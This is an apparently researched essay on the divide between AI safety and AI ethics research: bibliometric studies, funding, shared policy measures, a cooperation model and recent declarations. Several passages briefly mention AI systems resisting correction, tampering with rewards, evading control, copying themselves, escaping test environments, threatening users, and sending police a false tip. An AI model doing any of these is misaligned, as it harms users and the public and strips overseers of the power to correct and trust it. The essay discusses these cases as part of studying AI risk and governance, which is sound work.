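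Ethics authors were more than four times as likely as safety authors to confront the other field. The distraction claim may partly explain this, because it gives ethics researchers a reason to attack safety research, and safety researchers have no equally common complaint about ethics. But only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers confronted the other field, and most ethics authors did not confront anyone.

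### A language model as judge

In the version of the study that they revised in autumn 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to score these papers. They gave it the text of each paper and the scoring rules, and asked for the two scores and the reasons for them. They then checked it by scoring 272 papers by hand: the 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones.

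They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the papers, for example, a kappa of 0.48 would mean the judges agreed on 74 percent.

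The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. This was a sensible way to catch their own mistakes, but the higher figures don't measure independent agreement, because a plausible explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong score. The first pair of figures is a better guide to how much two readers would differ.

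The small numbers in the table are therefore uncertain. Even if the model had correctly classified all 100 disengaged papers in the check, as many as 3 percent of the other disengaged papers could plausibly belong in another category. That would be about 100 papers, three times the number classified as radical confrontation. An error of that size would hardly change the main finding, since more than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged.

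### Where the fields meet and where they don't

Papers that engage with the other field tend to be about values. Roughly 30 percent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, and 25 percent with reward modelling, a safety technique for teaching a system what people prefer. Each topic appears in only about 10 percent of disengaged papers. Authors who bridge the fields often take a technique from safety research and ask whose values developers should instil with it. Authors who confront safety research often object to the same technique because they think people's values conflict too much to combine into one target.

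Safety and ethics researchers almost never work together on technical robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its data are poor or someone is trying to fool it. About 20 percent of the disengaged papers deal with resistance to attacks and similar problems, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. The lack of confrontational papers suggests that the two sides are not fighting over this work. Safety researchers who study robustness don't seem to discuss it with ethics researchers, even though a face-recognition system that fails on poor photographs could lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

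Open disagreement was rare even among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. A second language model recorded whether the authors supported, qualified, disputed or merely described each risk and remedy they discussed. It made 1,254 judgements and found support in 71 percent, qualified support in 26 percent and disagreement in 1.4 percent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare these judgements with human ones, and an author can accept that a risk is real but object to the priority others give it. They do think the overlap is large enough to suggest problems both fields could work on.

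### How much safety research is about extinction

Safety and ethics researchers disengage from each other so much partly because most published safety research has little to do with the dispute. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review, searched two large research databases and followed up the references in 11 influential papers. It screened about 2,800 papers, kept 383, and sorted those by the kind of risk they addressed.

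The largest of the eight groups of papers concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples that make a classifier unreliable. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, systems that nobody can monitor properly, and machines that do dangerous things while learning. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with mathematical work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

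The search terms partly explain this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for papers about AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is an everyday word for methods that tolerate bad data. Many people who wrote those papers may never have called themselves safety researchers. The review also ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review shows that a large body of safety research is about ordinary failures, but it doesn't show how people who identify with the field divide their time.

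Any measurement of the gap between safety and ethics research depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, *Gender Shades* is safety research, and the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured lies within a single field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that safety researchers and organisations often describe their field in ways that conflict with this definition. A definition limited to work on extinction would exclude most of the robustness papers, and the remaining field would probably look more isolated.

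### Separate money, forums and journals

AI safety had its own donors and meeting places long before 2023. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a few private donors who supported the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and to mailing lists where the institute's members exchanged ideas with Bostrom for more than a decade. AI ethics developed separately, mostly in universities.

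*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the safety community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In its hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, uses their advice to choose a career, and later reads safety papers on them in her spare time. At each stage she meets people who already share her concerns. The community also received a lot of money in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

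Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some professors had accepted the fund's grants without looking into the ideas behind the money. She said she had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links with effective altruism. Her study set out to describe only the safety community, so it can't show whether AI ethics is any more open to outsiders.

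Transformer, a publication with ties to the community, makes some of the same criticism in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with the arrival of very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, partly because they think AI is moving too fast for peer review. To join the Alignment Forum, applicants must win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living.

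In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at the usual conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or were too busy and didn't want to. None of these reasons concerns AI ethics. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing similarly complain that newcomers from the safety community who study the inner workings of models ignore the existing literature and rediscover old methods. Safety researchers have no public dispute with that field about extinction, so if they neglect it too, the dispute over extinction can't fully explain their distance from AI ethics.

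The sources of funding may now be changing. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found that government funding overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up or funded research institutes. A public institute has less reason than a private donor to favour one community, although people who learned the subject on separate forums may keep working separately for years.

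Ethics researchers have had their own trouble getting published. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of the journal First Monday that included the study by Ahmed and colleagues, told Hendrix that papers about power in the AI industry had struggled to get published. Metcalf recalled earlier reviewers who had objected to naming power or to seeming negative about the research community. Gebru and Torres published their attack on the TESCREAL movements in the same issue, but neither study of the gap drew its ethics papers from First Monday, so a count of hostile papers based on those samples would miss it.

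### Neglect as a possible effect of the dispute

The research that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected includes about 105 disengaged papers for every confrontational one, and nearly twice as many bridging papers as confrontational ones. At least in print, mutual neglect is therefore far more common than hostility. The exchange between Hinton and Whittaker gives a very different impression of the two fields.

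The dispute could still do harm by causing neglect, as Bristow and colleagues feared. If it put a safety researcher off a joint project, her next paper would count as disengaged, just like a paper by someone who had never heard of the dispute. Most of the hostility also appeared outside research papers, in open letters, interviews and social media posts.

Neither study measures cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and differences between the communities, though they think these "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". These factors would be hard to separate from the disagreement itself. Donors who believed that preventing extinction should come first paid for much of the safety field, so its separate funding is partly a result of the existential-risk framing. Interviews with people who considered a joint project and then dropped it would reveal more than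 a count of joint papers, because the interviews could show whether those people disagreed about extinction, distrusted each other, or couldn't find anyone to pay for the project.

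## Why cooperate without agreeing, and on which measures

Researchers who seldom write papers together could still back the same law if each side has a reason to. Proposals to reconcile the two sides predate their public dispute of 2023. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) wanted to bring "presentist" and "futurist" experts together through their mutual interest in AI. He also proposed a new dividing line, with people who develop AI for intellectual reasons on one side. But a shared interest in AI is a weak basis for an alliance when many people on both sides want companies to build less of it, and other writers have offered better reasons to cooperate.

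### Shared causes

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat present and future problems as disconnected. Policies, research directions and collaborations started now could affect how advanced AI turns out, so anyone worried about the long term has a reason to care about them. Researchers who study privacy or bias could also use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning. These are stronger reasons for each side to read the other's work than for the two sides to campaign together.

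Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that AI's present harms and existential risks have common causes. Both had helped to write the Statement on AI Risk and collect signatures for it. One cause they named is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Their example is an algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and because racism had kept spending on Black patients low, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to improve efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

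Present harms and existential risks share less of a technical cause than they seem to. Once somebody noticed the mistake in the health algorithm, its designers could look for a better measure of need than cost. If Tegmark is right, a superintelligence with a bad goal would resist correction, and repairing the health algorithm doesn't show how to deal with that. Weak accountability is a better candidate for a shared cause. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test its products before release, whether the product is a hiring tool or a system that might escape control. Even this explanation doesn't fit the Dutch case well, because a tax authority has no competitors. The argument therefore supports joint rules about who is accountable for AI, but not the expectation that one technical breakthrough will solve both problems.

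### One measure, different reasons

An incompletely theorised agreement is agreement on a practical measure among people who support it for different, even conflicting, reasons. The idea comes from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it to explain how people with opposed theories can agree on a decision. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) cites Stix and Maas's suggestion that the two sides of the AI dispute could cooperate on a few measures in this way, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

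Such an agreement makes sense when people can't settle their disagreement soon and the problem is urgent. The dispute over extinction meets the first condition, since eight weeks of careful discussion barely changed the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. The second is more debatable, because someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, might prefer to keep arguing until one side has a better case.

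The two readers of the bank's mortgage file, for example, can want an audit for different reasons and, without discussing those reasons, agree on who should carry it out, which records the bank must hand over, and when.

They do need to agree on the details, though. Almost everyone would sign a declaration that developers should act responsibly, but an auditor couldn't check whether a developer had complied with it. An agreement can also break down in a situation that nobody discussed. Suppose both readers support audits of chatbots, and a new model passes every test for dangerous abilities but gives women worse medical advice than men. If the two sides never settled what happens after a mixed result, they may find that they had different laws in mind.

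This approach has some historical support. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete aims, and their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. But the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to sign, so it is hard to say how much the scientists' unity contributed.

### Small harms that add up

Someone who fears extinction might also have a direct reason to fight present harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" route, which is Tegmark's, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" route, which involves no superintelligence, many smaller AI harms weaken economies, political institutions and people's trust in one another, until society is so fragile that a further shock causes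 a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh explains the process with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one part, for example when a trading program makes an error. It spreads because other programs respond to it, and it grows if their responses feed back to the first program. Past some threshold, the whole market changes state. She thinks AI could cause many such disturbances at once in the economy, politics and the military, and that each would make society less able to absorb the next.

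Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has left people hardly able to reason together in public debate. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone. Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation hinders efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

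The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable but includes no estimate of its likelihood. Its trigger, an attack that cuts off electricity on three continents, would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the harms that built up beforehand.

Showing that a collapse would be permanent is a bigger difficulty. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why people could never rebuild, and a collapse from which they eventually recovered would not meet the definition of existential risk. The pandemic is an awkward example because the disruption it caused was worldwide but not permanent.

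Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to act on the theory. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic and governments can use it to decide what to monitor. But a realistic theory can still be useless for prediction, and she acknowledges that researchers have yet to work out which warning signs to look for. She proposes computer simulations as a next step.

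The accumulative theory doesn't have to be certain to support cooperation, because anyone who thinks this route has a real chance of ending in catastrophe has a reason to work against disinformation and insecure software now. Kasirzadeh thinks it also calls for a different kind of regulation. In her view, the decisive route calls for central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, while the accumulative route calls for many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they see, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She supports doing both. Narayanan and Kapoor could support the network of regulators without central control, since they want society to become better at absorbing shocks.

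The argument covers only some present harms. Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk could help to end civilisation, and the bank's refusal of the families probably couldn't. Someone who puts present harms first might also dislike the form of the argument. It makes a wrongful arrest matter because it might contribute to a future collapse, when the arrest was already a serious wrong to the person arrested.

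### Both dangers on one chart

Sætra and Danaher think that ordinary risk management could help the two sides talk. Companies routinely chart dangers by likelihood and impact. On Sætra and Danaher's example chart, a runaway AI that kills everyone has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is almost certain and has a lower impact. They stress that these placements are tentative.

Two principles guide the response. Proportionality means matching effort to the level of risk, and alignment means considering the risks together so that the responses are compatible. Sætra and Danaher compare this with a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive the move away from carbon, and competent managers would work on both problems.

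An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways: tolerate it, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. The pause letter called for temporary termination. A company could also accept the Statement on AI Risk and still tolerate the risk for now, which would at least make its position clear. Transfer would not work for extinction, because no insurer would survive to pay.

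This is a good answer to anyone who says society must choose between the two dangers, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each. Two risks in opposite corners of the chart can look equally serious, and a funder with one grant still has to choose between them. The chart also needs an estimate of likelihood, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has one.

Some critics would refuse to fill in the chart. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that choosing which risks to plot is a political act, and that people who see talk of existential risk as cover for a harmful ideology may feel that the method already concedes too much. They quote Bender's remark that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. The chart suits people who already agree to compare dangers by likelihood and size, but many of the people it would have to reconcile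 do not.

### What each side asked for

Arguments about why people could cooperate matter less if those people want different measures. Twelve days after the statement by Gebru and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned the pause letter's requests into seven recommendations for governments. The table compares the letter and this policy brief with that statement.

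| Subject | Pause letter and policy brief | Critics' statement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin; chatbots must identify themselves | People should always know when media are synthetic | Stated agreement |
| Liability | Developers of general-purpose and critical systems pay for harm | Builders answer for what their products produce | Close |
| Checks before release | Independent audits and certificates | Companies carry the burden of making tools safe | Same aim, but critics don't mention audits |
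| Disclosure | Developers reveal the risks that remain | Developers reveal training data and model designs | Partial |
| Who decides | No "unelected tech leaders"; new AI agencies | No tech leaders or academics who depend on them; a say for people affected | Partial |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices | Little |
| Computing power | Tracking, and risk assessments before large training runs | No request | None |
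| Research money | Public funds for technical safety research | No request | None |
| Larger models | A pause of at least six months | Rules to shape what companies build, not only how fast | Conflict over the remedy |

The overlap on liability is larger than the letter's few words on the subject suggest. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. This would apply to general-purpose systems and to any system with a function that could materially affect people's rights or wellbeing, so it would cover the mortgage software. If the developer had authorised the use, an injured person could claim against both the developer and the organisation that deployed the system, so neither the bank nor its supplier could escape liability by blaming the other.

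The brief also said more about present harms than the letter had. It mentioned credit scores that discriminate against ethnic groups, and called for governments to record incidents such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. The institute may have been responding to its critics, or it may have had more space. Either way, the critics' complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms applies less to the brief.

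In the rows without overlap, neither side's requests would stop the other from getting what it wants. A government could both track computing power and protect content moderators, for example. Only the pause was rejected outright, and even there Gebru and colleagues objected mainly to the portrayal of AI as a race in which the only choice left is how fast to go.

### Three measures that serve both aims

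Independent audits are the clearest shared measure. An auditor of the mortgage system could submit matched applications, compare refusals by race, and check whether the system predicts who will repay. An auditor of an advanced model could test whether it helps users make weapons or tries to evade human control. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system that copies itself without permission.

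The Future of Life Institute proposed that accredited outsiders should have to certify a system before anyone deploys it if the system is general-purpose, took a large amount of computing power to train, or is likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Any one of these conditions would be enough, so the rule would cover the mortgage system, which is not general-purpose and took little computing power to train.

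An audit still serves only the aims that someone writes a test for. If auditors spend all their time on weapons, an audit law that both sides supported will do nothing for borrowers.

Incident reporting helps by revealing patterns that no single victim could see. A person arrested because of a false match may think she was unlucky, but an agency with reports of several such arrests can see that the same software keeps failing. If models from different companies escaped their test environments, the agency could also learn of it and warn the rest of the industry. Safety researchers would gain records of near misses, which are almost the only direct evidence they can have before a catastrophe. The accumulative theory is another reason to collect reports from many sectors in one place.

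Whether a duty to report incidents works for both sides depends on which incidents it covers and how they are detected. If companies must report only events that kill many people or cost a great deal, wrongful arrests stay out of the records. The duty also begins only when somebody notices the incident, so reporting depends on monitoring. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police.

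The critics demanded disclosure of training data and model design, but safety researchers can use it too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about secrecy over data. Ethics researchers want to know whose work a company used and whether the data contain illegal or abusive material. Safety researchers want to know what a model could have learned from the data and what it has merely memorised. If the answers to a test were in the training data, for example, a high score is weak evidence of the model's ability, and the results of a safety test may be misleading for the same reason.

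Agreeing on the disclosure of model designs is harder. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to prevent leaks of their models, and publishing a full design would help others copy a dangerous system. Gebru and colleagues did not say who should receive the information. A company could publish where its data came from and show the design only to auditors and regulators. That would satisfy many safety researchers, but independent critics would have to trust the auditors, and some want disclosure so that they don't have to.

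### Three measures that divide

The two framings lead to conflicting views of a ban on superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter supporting a moratorium. Someone with the existential-risk framing would expect a ban to remove the danger by keeping superintelligence from being built. Someone who considers superintelligence a marketing fantasy would expect the ban to change nothing for content moderators or people refused loans, and to persuade the public that the fantasy is the real problem.

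The two sides agree more on what a ban should do than on why it is needed. Gebru and Torres also want researchers to stop pursuing general intelligence and to build systems for defined tasks. They could welcome a law that had this effect if its preamble didn't mention extinction. But legislators have to define what they are banning, and a definition based on how far a machine exceeds human ability would reopen the dispute.

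Limits on open-weight models divide people for more practical reasons. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without asking the company. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of Meta's LLaMa model, which anyone could copy after it leaked in March 2023. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the company can't recall copies already made. But open weights also let outsiders examine a model, and they protect users if the company changes its terms or withdraws its service. A rule against open weights would strengthen the few companies whose power the critics want to reduce.

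Ethics researchers don't all favour openness, however. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined, one argues that open weights are probably essential protection against a company's change of strategy, while another warns that open access may be "colonial" if people in poorer places can't afford to use it. Safety researchers also consider options short of a ban, and some have studied releasing models in stages. A compromise might therefore set stricter rules for models that could help someone make a weapon.

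Rules triggered only by computing power are attractive because governments can enforce them. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them. Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The Future of Life Institute, which reported his estimate, argued that computing power largely tracks a general-purpose model's capabilities and risks. It wanted developers to complete a risk assessment before they could use such large amounts.

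The rule would do little for people with the present-harms framing. A system that flags benefit fraud or guesses gender from a photograph needs far less computing power, and its harm depends on who uses it and on whom. Some papers that bridge the two fields also question whether more computing power always means more potential for harm. The institute itself expected better algorithms to reduce the resources needed, so that capable models would gradually fall below a fixed limit.

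The word "only" is the problem, because a law could cover a system based on either the computing power behind it or the decisions it makes, as the institute's own proposal for audits did. Brauner and Chan also recommend oversight of computing power on democratic grounds, since private companies alone now decide which risks the public must bear. Someone worried about concentrated power could support such oversight for that reason without believing any forecast about extinction.

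### Five problems for joint research

Some of the methods that laws depend on don't exist yet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for topics that safety and ethics researchers could study together. They used a language model to sort the contents of the 163 papers not classed as disengaged into 15 themes, then drew five problems from those themes.

- What a test of an AI system can prove. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting something else, such as the word "not". About three-quarters of the papers from each field deal with the reliability of safety claims.
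- How safeguards interfere with one another. Methods that reduce toxic language have made some models biased against marginalised groups, and it is harder to make a system both private and resistant to attack than to achieve only one of these.
- How to govern open models, so that technical work on misuse also takes account of who holds power and who can afford access.
- Whether many AI systems are safe together. Systems that each pass a test might collude, or might all fail at once because they share a component. Only six of the papers touch on this.
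- How the public can oversee companies that are racing one another. Of the papers that bridge the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics discuss public oversight with real knowledge and powers of enforcement.

The counts come from the model's unchecked sorting, so they deserve little trust. Preventing safeguards from interfering with each other is perhaps the best candidate for joint work, because neither field can do it alone. A safety team that tests only for attacks won't notice that its filter blocks text in a minority dialect. Nor will fairness tests alone show an ethics team that its correction has made the system easier to fool. Working on this problem together would also bring ethics researchers into technical robustness, where the two fields almost never overlap.

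### Approval is not yet cooperation

A measure that both sides approve of can still get no effort from either. Suppose a safety group and an ethics group each have 100 working days a year for campaigns. They are considering three measures, and winning any one of them takes 100 days. Each group scores the measures out of 10 by how much they would advance its main aim. The scores are invented.

| Measure | Safety group | Ethics group | Total |
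|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for research on controlling superintelligence | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Compensation for people whom AI systems wrongly refused | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Independent audits | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Audits have the highest total, and both groups would say in a survey that they support them. But each group scores 10 if it spends all its days on its own favourite and only 7 if it spends them on audits. The audit law therefore gets no days, although nobody opposes it and both groups have acted reasonably.

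If they share the work, each group spends 50 days on audits, which together is enough to win the law, and 50 on its own campaign. If half the effort wins half the result, such as a research fund half as large, each group scores 7 + 5 = 12 and is better off than before. If half a campaign wins nothing, each scores only 7, and they should work separately.

Even in the favourable case, each group has to trust the other. A law can't half pass, so if one group does its 50 days and the other drops out, the first has wasted them and scores 5, while the second goes back to its own campaign and scores 10. If p is the chance that the partner keeps its promise, sharing the work pays only when

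12p + 5(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Public insults are one way the dispute could block cooperation between people who want the same law. An insult doesn't change how useful an audit is to either group, but it can lower trust below the level at which joint work is worthwhile. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who began working on AI safety in 2022, said he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the remark and thinks it overstated, though less so than he would like. Groups with little trust in each other can still cooperate if they commit less at a time, for example by working ten days each and continuing only if the other side has done its share.

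### Objections to working together

Safety organisations have had richer donors, and an alliance between unequal partners tends to serve the stronger one. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the safety side is also better at recruiting students and at getting sympathetic people into influential jobs, though some on that side dispute the imbalance. The danger is greatest late in a negotiation. If legislators offer to pass the audit law without its tests for bias, the safety group gets nearly everything it wanted, while the ethics group gets almost nothing for its 50 days. The poorer partner has some power, because it can embarrass a coalition that claims broad support by withdrawing publicly. The partners can also agree beforehand which clauses neither will trade away. If the richer group refuses, the poorer one has good reason to work alone.

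Another worry is that people will adopt the other side's language but keep their own priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this can happen when groups share a stage without discussing their differences. The Future of Life Institute's brief gives some support for this worry. In it, the institute said AI companies had cut or abolished their "responsible AI" teams, and took this as a sign that they were neglecting safety and ethics. It then asked for more public money for technical safety research, and for at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratories to go to technical safety projects, but it set no such share for research on bias or working conditions. The institute may still have been sincere, since its recommendations on audits and liability would help people harmed today. But the example shows why critics should look at the budget and the wording of a bill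 rather than how often a partner mentions discrimination.

Some critics object to being publicly associated with the existential-risk camp. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Signing would have lent their reputations to talk of digital minds. The Future of Life Institute said that full consensus on the difficult issues wasn't possible. That is a poor answer for a letter, because a letter consists of its reasons and readers will assume that the signatories accept them. It works better for a bill, since a critic can testify for an audit requirement, cite wrongful arrests as her reason, and say in the same speech that she thinks fear of superintelligence is nonsense.

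The harm the association does depends partly on whether the distraction claim is true. Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first heard about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics, but he calls the evidence inconclusive. He also observes that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. If so, safety groups have less to give up in a truce and can recommend one more easily.

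Cooperation could also make both fields less independent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour work on shared problems, but they accept that separate communities can follow lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute, and that confrontation is sometimes the right response. If Buolamwini and Gebru had needed approval from engineers at the companies whose face software they tested, they might have settled for a milder test. Two teams that distrust each other's assumptions are also more likely to catch mistakes than a single team that has agreed on a method. A premature compromise might also end a discussion that would have led both sides to something better.

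This is a strong objection to merging the fields, but a much weaker one to a joint campaign for a particular law. Supporters of an audit requirement don't have to use the same tests, and the law could require two auditors with different methods to publish separate reports. If one auditor approves a system and the other fails it, the public will learn about a disagreement that a joint report might have hidden.

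## What happened when the two sides acted together

People from both sides have worked on some of the same declarations, reports and laws since 2023. The broadest coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026, when Tegmark's institute brought campaigners worried about extinction together with unions, civil liberties groups, churches and supporters of President Trump. Meredith Whittaker signed the resulting declaration, but Gebru and Bender had not signed by April. Several joint efforts achieved little, but industry opposition and party politics usually explain this better than the quarrel over extinction does.

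### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter appeal than its pause letter. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause of 2023, the ban has no end date, but it covers only systems that nobody has built. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought any reasonable version would leave AI development largely unaffected for the next few years. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he valued the statement mainly as a way for people who oppose superintelligence to find out how many others agree.

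Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described the statement's signatories as a mixture of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. They included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

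The introduction gives people with different worries a reason to sign by mentioning lost jobs, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction. But the statement proposes only a ban on superintelligence, which would do nothing about AI systems already in use. Futurism objected that AI doesn't have to reach superintelligence to cause chaos, since chatbots and image generators already spread misinformation and nonconsensual pornography, and have contributed to mental health crises that ended in homelessness, jail or death. Gebru and colleagues had made much the same complaint about the pause letter.

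No government has adopted the ban. The critics' objection poorly explains this, because the companies that would have to obey the ban did not want it and had far more influence over governments than the critics did. Sam Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which required nothing of him, but Futurism noted that he did not sign this one.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute's next appeal dealt with present harms at much greater length. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that about 90 people gathered in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming. The group included church leaders, union representatives, Trump supporters and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Participants told her that Tegmark had invited them. The institute had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in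 Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the appeal although she could not attend.

The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, they had produced 23 principles for AI research, whose supporters included Altman, Musk and Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies tended to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. Leaving them out answered one of the critics' oldest complaints. At Bletchley in 2023, companies had seats but the workers most affected by AI did not. The New Orleans meeting included those workers, though Tegmark's institute still chose the guests.

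The guests included people from both sides of the dispute. The Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting listed a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who oversaw technical work on algorithmic justice, and staff from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which studies how present AI systems affect people's lives. It also listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI US. The entry for Demand Progress, an advocacy group, described everyone worried about AI as on the same side and called the tension between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides".

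According to Nguyen, 94 percent of attendees approved of even the least popular principle. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Tegmark had invited people who were already unhappy with the AI companies, and some of the principles, such as "genuine value creation" and "shared prosperity", are hard to oppose. People who agree on such phrases may still disagree about what a law should require. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed the declaration but warned that its provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

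### What the 33 principles cover

The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings. The table sorts some of them by whether they more directly address existential risk or present harms, although many address both.

| Heading | Number of principles | More directly about extinction or loss of control | More directly about present harms |
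|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Conditional ban on superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown | Honest claims about what products can do |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | Nothing that irreversibly limits humanity's future options | No monopolies or government bailouts |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | None | Protection of children; tests of chatbots for suicide risk; labels on AI-generated content |
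| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No AI systems designed so that they deserve legal personhood | Power over personal data, including data used for training |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives who cause catastrophic harm | Liability for defects; a way to find out why a system caused harm |

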